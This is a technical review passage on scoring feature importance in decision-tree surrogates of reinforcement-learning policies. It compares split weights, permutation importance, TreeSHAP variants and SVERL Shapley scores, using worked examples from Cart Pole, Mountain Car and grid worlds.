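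Ding and colleagues describe three ways to score features in a soft tree. The simplest adds up the weight vectors of the splits on the most probable path. A variant multiplies each weight vector by the probability of the branch taken. The last uses the gradient of the tree's output. Averaging any of these scores over an episode gives an importance for each feature.

At a single split, the slope formula multiplies each feature's weight wf by the same factor, so the weights have the same ratios as the slopes. The weights can therefore rank the features directly, as long as the features share a common scale and the leaves on the two sides, A and B, differ. If A equals B, the split has no effect, however large its weights.

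Adding weights from several splits is not safe, because each split has a different factor. The signs are also arbitrary, because negating a split's weights and threshold and swapping its branches leaves the policy unchanged but flips the sign of that split's contribution to the sum. Weighting by probability can also rank splits in the opposite order from the gradient. It favours splits that the state passes by a wide margin, while s·(1 − s) is largest for a state on the boundary, where a small change could alter the action.

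Ding and colleagues' Cart Pole example meets most of these conditions. They trained a cascading decision tree, in which one soft tree computes a few weighted sums of the features and another uses those sums to choose the action. Their tree used two sums, and both put much larger weights on the pole's angle and angular velocity than on the cart's position and velocity, in similar proportions across the two. So the interpretation of which features matter doesn't depend on which sum a split uses, and it matches the simple rule. The tree learned the task directly rather than by imitating a network.

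The results for imitation were less encouraging. Ding and colleagues trained three soft trees of the same depth to imitate a hand-written LunarLander controller. The trees chose the same action as the controller in 96 to 98 percent of states, but their feature scores differed considerably under all three methods. Differences in the summed weights could be harmless, since different weights can describe the same policy. But the gradient depends only on the function the tree computes, so differences in the gradient mean the trees respond differently to small changes in the input.

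A soft tree's weights also stop describing the policy if someone simplifies the tree afterwards. A common procedure keeps only the largest weight at each split and makes the split hard. In Cart Pole, this reduced a depth-3 soft tree's average reward from 500 to 42.5 and its agreement with the controller from 94.5 to 50 percent, so the smaller weights mattered. SPLIT-PO avoids the mismatch by using hard, one-feature splits whenever the policy acts during training, and soft splits only to calculate the updates.

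### A formula based on values instead of slopes

Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute importance to features without using gradients. They start with a function that is 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and let the user decide how much credit each feature gets for it. Combinations of such functions can approximate any continuous function, so the credit chosen for each box determines the attribution for the whole function.

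For a continuous function made of linear pieces, the result is

attribution of f = sum over pieces P of μ(P) × (prediction at the centre of mass of P)

Here μ is a measure that distributes weight over the input space, and it can differ for each feature and each state. μ(P) is the weight on piece P, and μ also determines the centre of mass. The formula assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1, that the attributions for a sum of functions equal the sum of their separate attributions, and that tiny changes in a function's outputs cause only small changes in its attributions. It applies exactly to networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero, because these networks compute continuous functions made of linear pieces.

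CART trees are not continuous, but they already consist of boxes, so the formula needs only the additivity assumption. The prediction at the centre of mass is the leaf's constant. A linear model tree has sloped pieces that usually don't meet at the thresholds, so the published result doesn't cover it, although the same sum is easy to calculate.

The user still has to choose μ. One option is to fix the feature at its value in the state and average over the recorded values of the others, which gives a partial dependence plot. For y = 1[x1 > 0] + 0.2·x2, the attribution of x1 is then 1 or 0, and the attribution of x2 is 0.5 + 0.2·x2. The attribution of x1 includes the full height of the step because the formula uses predictions rather than slopes. But the attributions add up to 0.5 more than the prediction, so this choice does not satisfy completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept this because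 they consider completeness too restrictive.

Another choice of μ recovers the coefficients of a linear function, but it puts all the weight on states where every feature except the one being scored is zero, and a control policy may never visit such states. It also works only for a function without an intercept. In a leaf regression with intercept w0, this μ gives feature f a score of wf + 2·w0 instead of wf.

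## Do permutation tests and Shapley values avoid the problem?

The scores described so far use weights, slopes or thresholds from inside the tree, and each fails for some type of leaf. Permutation importance and Shapley values use only the tree's predictions, so they work whether a leaf holds a constant, a regression or any other function. Both rank x1 above x2 in the two-leaf tree where the influence formula gave both features zero. But they usually require predictions for states that combine values from different records, and the policy may never visit such states.

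### Shuffling one feature

A feature's permutation importance is the rise in the tree's error after an analyst shuffles that feature's values among the records, usually averaged over several shuffles. For a surrogate that predicts Q-values, a natural error measure is the mean squared difference between the tree's prediction and the network's Q-value in the original, unshuffled state.

In an additive model, f = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + …, shuffling x1 changes only the first term. If the tree matched the network perfectly before the shuffle, the new error is the whole importance:

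importance of x1 = average of (g1(x1) − g1(x1′))² = 2·Var(g1)

Here x1′ is the value that the shuffle moved into the record. It has the same distribution as x1 and is independent of it, so the difference has twice the variance of g1. In a linear model the importance becomes 2·w²·Var(x), as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves. The result holds even if the fit is imperfect, because the errors of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with its features.

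The table applies the measure to y = x1² + 0.2·x2 and to two of the trees that imitate it.

| Model | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| The function itself | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| Two linear leaves, split at x1 = 0 | 0.167 | 0.027 |
| Three constant leaves, split at x1 = ±0.71 | 0.134 | 0 |

For the function itself, the scores split 87 to 13, the same as the variance shares. For the tree with two linear leaves, they split 86 to 14. In the three-leaf tree, x2 still scores zero, but this now correctly describes the tree, whose predictions ignore x2.

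Interactions don't cause cancellation either. When the features vary independently, permutation importance equals 2·Var(y) times the total-effect index. For y = x1·x2, where the regression coefficients and first-order Sobol indices are all zero, each feature scores 2/9. In the tree for x1 AND x2, each feature scores 1/4 whichever one is at the root. But each feature's score includes the whole of any interaction it is involved in, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total.

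### States that the policy never visits

Shuffling a feature breaks its relation to all the others. In Mountain Car, a car that has just turned round high on the left slope is moving slowly, but a shuffle can give it the speed of a car crossing the valley floor. The tree will still return a Q-value for this impossible state, although no record influenced its prediction there.

Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every record, with mean 0 and variance 1. The three leaf regressions below then make identical predictions on all the records, so no fidelity test on those records can distinguish them.

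| Leaf regression | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2·x1 | 8 | 0 |
| 11·x1 − 9·x2 | 242 | 162 |

The scores differ only because the regressions disagree about states where x1 and x2 are different. Features in real recordings are rarely exact copies, but strong correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. With constant leaves, the prediction for a shuffled state must stay within the range of the leaf values, which limits the damage, but linear leaves have no such limit.

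*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* says in its subtitle that variable importance "Requires at least One More Model". One option is to remove the feature, refit the model and measure how much the error rises. In a linear model, the rise is w² times the variance of the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. In the earlier Mountain Car example, with a correlation of 0.5 between position and velocity, this gives 6.75 for position and 12 for velocity, the same amounts that LMG credits to each feature when it enters last. Ordinary shuffling gives 18 and 32, whatever the correlation.

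*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three other remedies. Conditional model reliance replaces a feature only with values that are plausible given the other features. Knockoffs are artificial features that preserve the original correlations. The third remedy uses accumulated local effects, which add up the changes in prediction over small steps, and restricts them to avoid feature combinations far from the data. Borgonovo and colleagues report that these remedies reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

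Methods that account for the correlations measure something different, though. If x2 is a copy of x1, removing either feature and refitting does not worsen the fit, so both score zero. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know which sensor the system can do without, but someone who wants to know what the policy responds to might wrongly conclude that neither feature matters.

### Revealing features one at a time

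The Shapley value divides a single prediction among the features. The calculation starts from the average prediction, when no feature is known, and reveals the features one by one. Each feature receives the change in the prediction at the moment it is revealed. Since the change depends on what is already known, the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

attribution of f = sum over sets S without f of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × (v(S and f) − v(S))

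Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before f.

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) lists four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point. A feature that never changes v gets zero. Two features with the same effect on v in every set get equal credit. The attributions are linear, so those for a sum of two models are the sums of the models' separate attributions.

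Shapley's uniqueness proof doesn't specify the value function v. A tree can't make a prediction with half of its inputs missing, so someone has to define its output when only some features are known. Sarpong and Commey describe this choice as often the most consequential in Shapley-based attribution. The interventional version fills in the missing features from a randomly chosen background record. The conditional version averages predictions over the states that share the known values. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

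*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the difference is easy to calculate. A tree first tests x2. If x2 is negative, the tree predicts 2.03. Otherwise it tests x1, and predicts 1 if x1 is negative and 2 if x1 is positive. The features are correlated, and the average prediction is 1.74.

Take a state with x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0.5. The tree predicts 1, which is 0.74 below average. To calculate the interventional values, compare this state with each kind of background record and then average the results:

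| Background record | Share of records | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 33% | 0 | −1.03 |
| x1 positive, x2 negative | 1% | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| x1 negative, x2 positive | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Both positive | 39% | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Only the second row depends on the order in which the features change. If x1 changes first, the prediction stays at 2.03 and then falls to 1 when x2 changes. If x2 changes first, the prediction falls to 2 and then to 1 when x1 changes. Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives −0.5 for x1 (the average of 0 and −1) and −0.53 for x2 (the average of −1.03 and −0.03).

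Interventional TreeSHAP, an algorithm from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), gets the same result without listing the orders. It sends the state and the background record down the tree together, following a single branch as long as both fall on the same side of each split. When they separate, it follows both branches and tracks, for each, whether the tested feature must come from the state or from the background record.

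Suppose reaching a leaf requires *a* features from the state and *b* from the background record. Each of the *a* features then gains the leaf's value times (*a* − 1)!·*b*!/(*a* + *b*)!, and each of the *b* features loses the leaf's value times *a*!·(*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)!. For the second row of the table, x1 gains 0.5 from the leaf that predicts 1 and loses 1 from the leaf that predicts 2. The algorithm visits each leaf at most once per background record, so its running time doesn't double with every added feature.

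### Weighting the branches by training counts

Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP to correct the inconsistencies of split-based scores. The original algorithm uses no background records. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this path-dependent version.

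In the example, suppose only x2 is known. The algorithm follows the positive branch to the split on x1, where the records divide 27 to 39, so the average prediction is 1.59. If only x1 is known, the algorithm has to average at the root. There, 34 percent of the records went to the leaf that predicts 2.03. The other 66 percent went to the split on x1, where the algorithm uses the known value and predicts 1, so the average is 1.35.

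Filom and colleagues then build a second tree that tests x1 first and x2 on both sides. Its predictions are identical for every state, but the path-dependent attributions change:

| Method | Average if only x1 is known | Average if only x2 is known | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Path-dependent, x2 at the root | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
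| Path-dependent, x1 at the root | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |

The first tree makes x1 look twice as influential as x2, and the second reverses the order. This happens because the records at a lower split have already passed the test at the root. When the root feature is known, the algorithm therefore uses a conditional average, which takes the correlation into account. When only the lower feature is known, it uses an interventional average, which ignores the correlation. The tree's structure determines how the path-dependent score mixes the two.

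Filom and colleagues chose numbers for which the two possible first splits reduce the variance almost equally, so a small change in the sample could determine which tree the algorithm builds. The order of the attributions reverses for at least 27 percent of the records.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent scores can fail to converge to the interventional values even with unlimited records. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

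In practice the two versions can agree closely. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) compared them on models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Among the models' 13 features, about ten pairs had rank correlations of at least 0.4. The importance rankings still had rank correlations of at least 0.989 across the two versions, different random seeds and different parts of the data.

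That result is reassuring about importance rankings from large ensembles. Each model combined several hundred trees, whose different split orders can partly average out, and each ranking summarised many predictions. But a policy surrogate is often a single tree with one order of splits, and its users may want an attribution for one state. Padi and colleagues also found that removing the top-ranked features and retraining the models harmed predictions more than removing random features did. However, rankings from permutation importance and from the variance-like gain at each split did about as well as TreeSHAP in this test.

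### Interventional or conditional values?

Interventional values have the same weakness as permutation importance, because they also depend on the tree's predictions for unrealistic states. The three regressions in the earlier example agree whenever x1 = x2. In a state where both features are 1, the interventional values are 1 and 1 for the first regression, 2 and 0 for the second, and 11 and −9 for the third. The conditional values are 1 and 1 for all three, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

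But conditional Shapley values give x2 half the credit in the regression 2·x1, which doesn't contain x2. As with LMG, this is appropriate if the score is meant to measure the information in the data. Only interventional Shapley values guarantee a score of zero for a feature the tree doesn't use.

The interventional version is also faster to compute. Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees*, cite a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm computes exact conditional values for trees in general. For a surrogate, though, interventional values are exact only for the tree. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues warn that fitting a tree to a black-box model to use a fast tree algorithm adds a source of error, and that the result describes the original model only under further assumptions about states outside the data.

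### Linear leaves

With constant leaves, a feature can change the prediction only by changing which leaf the input reaches, so TreeSHAP ignores features that the splits along the path don't test. A linear leaf also responds to features that the tree never splits on. Zern and colleagues extend interventional TreeSHAP to include these effects.

The descent through the tree is the same. At each leaf, the algorithm now has three groups of features: those that must come from the state, those that must come from the background record, and those that can come from either. A feature in the last group changes the prediction without changing the leaf, and receives

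w·(x − r) × a!·b!/(a + b + 1)!

where w is its coefficient in the leaf, x its value in the state and r its value in the background record. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which the other features have already led to this leaf and have not yet led away from it. The features that determine the leaf share the credit for the prediction gained or lost when the leaf changes.

The two-leaf surrogate computes |x1| − 1/6 + 0.2·x2. The state x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1 reaches the right leaf, and a background record with x1 = −0.8 and x2 = 0 reaches the left. Changing x1 from the record's value to the state's value lowers the prediction from 0.63 to 0.33 if x1 changes first, and from 0.83 to 0.53 if x2 has already changed, so x1 receives −0.3 in either order. The coefficient of x2 is 0.2 in both leaves, and each leaf is active in one of the two orders when x2 changes, so x2 receives 0.1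 from each leaf.

For any background record with values r1 and r2, x1 receives 0.5 − |r1| and x2 receives 0.2·(1 − r2). Since |x1| averages 0.5 and x2 averages 0, the interventional Shapley values for this state are 0 for x1 and 0.2 for x2.

Zern and colleagues point out that the algorithm, unlike the leaf coefficients, also credits the splits that led to the leaf. In the earlier Cart Pole example, cart position therefore gets the same credit for the jump in Q-value as the path attribution gave it.

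The amount of computation grows with the number of background records. For the docking tree with 312 leaves, 100 background records could require 31,200 leaf calculations per output, compared with one for Gjærum and colleagues' formula. Using fewer records reduces the computation but makes the Shapley values less accurate. On one computer-activity dataset, values computed with 100 background records reproduced 79 percent of the variance of those computed with the full dataset, and 1,000 records reproduced 98 percent.

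Zern and colleagues therefore group the background records by the branches they would take. Because the leaf functions are linear, the algorithm needs only each group's size and average record. On the computer-activity data, the grouping took 2.4 seconds and explaining 100 predictions then took 1.2 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds when going through 1,000 records separately. On the largest dataset, with about 515,000 records, the grouping took 6,116 seconds, so it would save time only for someone explaining many predictions.

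The shortcut fails for curved leaves, because the average output of a curve differs from its output at the average input. The definition of the Shapley value still applies, but the software may have to try every combination of features. Cart Pole has only 16 combinations per background record, but the 50 features of the multi-agent policies have too many to try, so analysts would have to sample the orders in which features are added.

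### An attribution of zero where the slope is 1

In the two-leaf surrogate, the slope of x1 at x1 = 0.5 is 1, but its interventional Shapley value is 0. The slope describes a small change from the current state: raising x1 to 0.6 raises the Q-value by 0.1. The Shapley value compares the current state with the background records. Half of them have a larger |x1| and half a smaller one, and the differences cancel, so x1 = 0.5 doesn't move the prediction away from its average.

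An operator about to adjust x1 needs the slope. Someone who wants to know why this state has a higher Q-value than usual needs the comparison, and the answer is that x2 is unusually high. The leaf formula's values of 0.71 and 0.29 help neither person, because the formula compares the features with their zero points.

A zero attribution in one state is also weak evidence about a feature's importance. The attribution of x1 is 0.5 at x1 = 1 and −0.5 at x1 = 0. Analysts often measure importance by averaging the absolute attributions over many states, which gives 0.25 for x1 and 0.10 for x2.

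Interactions can hide a feature's effect in a way that no comparison of states explains. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues use the function x1 + 2·x1·x2, with both features averaging zero. When x2 = −1, the output is −x1, so it falls as x1 rises. Yet if the features are also independent, the interventional Shapley value of x1 is zero there whatever x1 is, and x2 gets all the credit.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) derive a formula that explains this. A feature's interventional Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction that includes it: half of each two-way interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Here x1's own effect is x1 and its half of the interaction is −x1, so the two cancel.

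Reporting the two parts separately would avoid the cancellation. Lundberg and colleagues define interaction values that do this for pairs of features, and Muschalik and colleagues extend them to larger groups. In their example of a house price in California, most of the credit that latitude receives comes from its interaction with longitude, because the price depends on the exact location. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also shows how to calculate exact interactions for trees with linear leaves. The drawback is that the list of interactions can get long. The four features of Cart Pole have six pairs, and 50 features have 1,225.

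### Can an irrelevant feature get all the credit?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter for a prediction. They consider sets of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal set.

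A tree with three constant leaves is enough to show the conflict. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common:

- if x1 = 1, the tree predicts 1
- if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, it predicts 0
- if x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, it predicts 4

In the state where both features are 1, knowing x1 guarantees a prediction of 1. If only x2 is known, the prediction could be 0 or 1. So x1 is relevant and x2 irrelevant, but their Shapley values are 0 for x1 and −0.5 for x2.

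The average prediction is 1.5. If x1 comes first, it lowers the average prediction to 1, and x2 then changes nothing. If x2 comes first, it lowers the average prediction to 0.5 by ruling out the leaf that predicts 4, and x1 then raises it to 1. The two changes for x1, −0.5 and 0.5, cancel.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that x2 is irrelevant only in the current state, where x1 = 1. The tree uses x2 when x1 is not 1, and a feature's Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only if the feature never affects the output. Laberge and Pequignot describe Shapley values as answers to contrastive questions, such as why a model assigns one person a higher risk than another. Here the question is why the prediction differs from the 4 predicted when both features are 0, and the value of x2 is part of the answer.

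The reply is correct, but it doesn't help a reader who takes a score of zero to mean that x1 made no difference to the prediction. Changing v would fix the example. If v is 1 when the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, x1 gets an attribution of 1 and x2 gets 0. With a tree, the reader can also look at the path, which is the single test x1 = 1.

### The impossibility theorem

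*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) raises a more general objection. It covers attributions that are complete (they add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. The paper proves that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near a given input.

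The two-leaf surrogate shows why. The table compares the x1 part of its function with two alternatives, all at x1 = 0.5:

| Function of x1 | Value | Average over all states | Shapley value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x1\| | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − \|x1\| | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

When x1 has a Shapley value of zero, increasing x1 may raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Someone who used the Shapley value to decide which way to change x1 would be guessing. Trees with one or two linear leaves can represent all three functions exactly, so the problem can occur even in a small surrogate.

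Sarpong and Commey interpret the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. In their view, asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Completeness and linearity are compatible with each other, since the Shapley value satisfies both. The theorem shows that they conflict with using the scores to predict local behaviour.

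Choosing a baseline close to the state can reduce the conflict. With a baseline of x1 = 0.4, the three functions in the table have attributions of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which match the signs of their slopes. But this works only if the function doesn't change direction between the baseline and the states the user cares about, and a tree's output can change direction at any threshold.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to carry it out directly. This is easy with a surrogate. To learn what happens when x1 rises to 0.6, the user can run the tree with x1 set to 0.6.

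## Should the score explain a policy's values, its actions or its returns?

Every importance formula explains some output, and in most of the examples so far that output was a single Q-value. But an agent chooses an action by comparing the Q-values of all its actions, so a feature that raises them all equally has no effect on the choice.

Suppose a network computes

Q(left) = 10·x1 + x2

Q(right) = 10·x1 − x2

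where x1 and x2 are again independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. In each Q-value, x1 accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99 percent. But the two Q-values differ by 2·x2, so the agent goes left when x2 is positive and right when x2 is negative, whatever x1 is.

A different formula doesn't help. Both functions are linear with independent inputs, which is when the measures in the earlier sections work best. Standardised coefficients, average squared gradients, permutation importance and average absolute Shapley values all rank x1 first, by a factor of 10 or 100. That ranking is correct for the Q-values, but x1 doesn't affect any decision.

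Real tasks have features like x1. In Mountain Car, being close to the flag raises the Q-values of all three actions, because fewer steps remain. The published LMUT scores come from trees that predict Q-values, so they may partly reflect effects that are shared by all actions.

The output also determines which tree the algorithm builds. With unlimited data, CART's first 15 splits on Q(left) all use x1. This tree has 16 constant leaves and explains 98.6 percent of the variance, but never tests x2. The tree for Q(right) is identical, so the two trees predict the same value in every state and the agent cannot use them to choose between left and right.

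This may help explain a result in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021). Li, Yu and colleagues fitted trees to either a network's actions or its Q-values, with size limits ranging from 1 to 63 nodes. In Cart Pole, the action trees scored between 70 and 191 points out of 200, while the Q-value trees scored at most 27. In Mountain Car, the action trees averaged between −95 and −118, while the Q-value trees scored −200 at every size. The paper gives no cause, but small Q-value trees would fail this way if they used up their splits on what the actions' Q-values have in common. The gap was much smaller in a commercial fighting game, where the Q-value tree scored 182 and the action tree 188.

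### Five outputs to choose from

| Output | What a leaf holds | Measures that apply | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of one action | a constant, linear or curved function | all those in the earlier sections | how the action compares with the others |
| Advantage of one action | a constant, linear or curved function | all those in the earlier sections | how good the state is |
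| Action probabilities | a probability for each action | variance, permutation and Shapley measures, and slopes if the leaf is a smooth function | how much the choice matters |
| Chosen action | a category | Gini importance, the share of actions that change after shuffling, Shapley values of the action's 0-or-1 probability | how close the choice was, and how much it matters |
| Expected return | nothing, because someone has to run the policy | the change in return when the agent acts without a feature | which action the feature favours |

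An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state, V, the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy. In the two-action example, V is the higher of the two Q-values, 10·x1 + |x2|. The advantage of going left is therefore 0 when x2 is positive and 2·x2 when x2 is negative. It doesn't depend on x1, and a tree with one split at x2 = 0 and two linear leaves reproduces it exactly.

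A feature can still affect the size of an advantage without affecting the decision. If the two Q-values differed by x2·(2 + x1), x1 would change the size of the difference but never which action is better.

In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues fit trees to advantages to see when one action outperforms the others. Their trees have constant leaves and take the action as an extra input. Most of the other inputs are numbers that a neural network extracts for each object on the screen. In Flappy Bird, a 62-leaf tree explained as much variance as a 1,007-leaf tree that used raw pixels. One of its rules predicts an advantage of 0.23 for moving down when two of the extracted numbers exceed their thresholds. One of these numbers tracks the bird's vertical distance from a pillar, and setting it to zero lowered the predicted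 advantage to 0.11.

When the action is an input to the tree, impurity importance can depend on the order of the splits. In the two-action example, left and right have the same average advantage, −0.5, so a first split on the action removes no variance. Neither does a first split at x2 = 0, as in the exclusive-or problem. If the tree splits on the action and then on x2, x2 gets all the importance. In the opposite order, the action gets all of it and x2 scores zero, although x2 determines every decision. The search algorithm of Liu, Sun and colleagues looks several splits ahead, so it can find such pairs of splits, but their order still determines the scores. Fitting a separate tree for each action avoids the problem.

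Action probabilities suit networks that output them directly. Since the probabilities in a state add up to 1, a feature that makes one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. For networks that output Q-values, Li, Yu and colleagues make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. In the example, this gives

probability of left = 1/(1 + exp(−2·x2))

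which runs from 0.12 to 0.88 and does not depend on x1. The conversion is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, however. Multiplying every reward by 10 would push most of the probabilities close to 0 or 1, even though the agent would make the same choices.

### Actions as categories

A tree that outputs the chosen action has a category in each leaf. Software might store the actions in Mountain Car as 0 for left, 1 for no push and 2 for right, but these numbers are only labels. Averaging left and right would give 1, which means no push.

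Variance is no more meaningful. A node split evenly between left and right has a variance of 1, while a node split evenly between left and no push has a variance of 0.25. Swapping the labels for right and no push reverses the two results. Slopes fail too, because the action changes only at boundaries, by an amount that depends on the labels. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) reject a Shapley formula that averages discrete actions for the same reason.

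The Gini index gives each action its own column of zeros and ones, so it equals 0.5 in both nodes however the actions are labelled. Permutation importance can use the share of states in which shuffling a feature changes the action. In the two-action example, that share is 0 percent for x1 and 50 percent for x2.

Both measures count every changed action equally, but going the wrong way loses 0.002 when x2 is 0.001 and loses 2 when x2 is 1. An analyst who wants the score to reflect this difference has to bring back the Q-values or measure returns.

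Continuous actions don't have these problems. The thruster forces in the docking task have a natural order and scale, so a tree that predicts them can have linear leaves, and both slopes and variances are meaningful.

### Behaviour, value prediction and performance

Beechey and colleagues developed a framework called SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. The authors extended it in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). The framework uses three versions of v, the output when only some features are known:

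- For behaviour, v is the probability of an action, averaged over the visited states that share the known feature values.
- For value prediction, v is the predicted return, averaged over the same states.
- For performance, v is the return that the agent would actually get if it used the averaged action probabilities in the state being explained and its full policy everywhere else.

A feature's score can be very different depending on whether it explains the policy's values, its actions or its returns. The two-action example shows this at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.1, where the agent goes left. We assume that the Q-values are accurate and that the agent doesn't return to this state.

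| Target | All features known | No features known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value prediction | 8.1 | 0.5 | 8 | −0.4 |
| Behaviour (probability of left) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Performance | 8.1 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

For value prediction, x2 scores below zero because its absolute value is lower than average. For behaviour, it gets all the credit for the choice of left. Its performance score is only 0.1, because choosing randomly between left and right would lower the agent's return by that much on average.

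Beechey and colleagues use an example in which a vehicle passes two road signs, each with a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but the roads to the left and right are equally long. The second sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and turning right there takes the vehicle off the map. Each action costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. In this example, direction and distance always receive equal scores:

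| Junction | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Value prediction | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 each | −0.25 each | 0 each |
| Second | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 2.5 each |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn, but the return is 8 either way, so the performance scores are zero. The value prediction scores are negative because 8 is below the average of 8.5 over the two junctions. At the second junction, the correct turn returns 9 and a random turn returns 4 on average. The two features share the difference of 5.

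The scores are equal because they are calculated from conditional averages. The vehicle meets each sign only once, so either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction and the turn. Even if the policy used only the direction, the distance would still get half of the credit. Beechey and colleagues show that for an agent that follows the direction and turns at random without it, the behaviour scores would be 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance. They accept interventional values as an alternative but prefer conditional ones, because interventional values depend on how the policy responds to impossible states.

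### Errors from explaining the wrong output

Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues argue that the resulting scores explain neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance, and give examples of errors in both directions.

In a small grid where the best move is always north, the Q-value of moving north is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row. The vertical coordinate therefore gets a value prediction score of −0.5 in the lower row. But knowing the coordinate doesn't change the move or the return, so its performance score is zero.

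In Tic-Tac-Toe against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every state and all nine squares get a value prediction score of zero. But in a position where the agent must block a line, the opponent's two marks determine whether it draws or loses, so they get the highest performance scores.

Behaviour scores can also mislead someone interested in performance. In one state of another grid, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action. But the two contribute equally to performance, because knowing the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst action more likely.

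Partial information can reduce performance. In a grid with five squares, the agent should move east from square 1 and north from the others. Without any coordinates, it moves east with probability 1/7. If it is in square 2 and knows only the vertical coordinate, it can't tell whether it is in square 1 or 2, so it moves east with probability 1/3. The expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5, so the vertical coordinate gets a performance score of −0.17. The horizontal coordinate, which identifies the correct move, gets 0.33.

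The differences also appear in larger problems. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, two mines and about 175,000 states. In the two successive states they examined, the same square had the highest scores for both behaviour and performance. The agent opened this square in the first state, revealing the only number that determined the position of the second mine. For value prediction, opened squares generally scored above zero and unopened squares below zero, because states with more opened squares tend to be safer.

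### From one state to the whole policy

Beechey and colleagues prove that, for any policy, averaging these attributions over all the states the policy visits gives exactly zero for both behaviour and value prediction. The positive and negative deviations cancel because the comparison point is an average over the same states. For behaviour in the two-action example, averaging absolute values instead gives 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

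Performance scores need not cancel when averaged, because they compare the agent's return with the return it would get by acting on less information. In the two-action example, they average 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2 without taking absolute values. Beechey and colleagues also define a version that hides features in every state, so it includes the effect of repeated mistakes. In one grid, this version gave 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one.

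Calculating exact scores requires averaging over states for every combination of features. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore trained neural networks to estimate the scores. They tested the method on versions of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training for behaviour scores still converged, but nobody could calculate the exact values to check the results.

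All these experiments use discrete states. In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, two recorded states almost never have exactly the same velocity, so the conditional averages require a model of which states are likely. Beechey and Şimşek leave open both this problem and whether the scores help people understand an agent.

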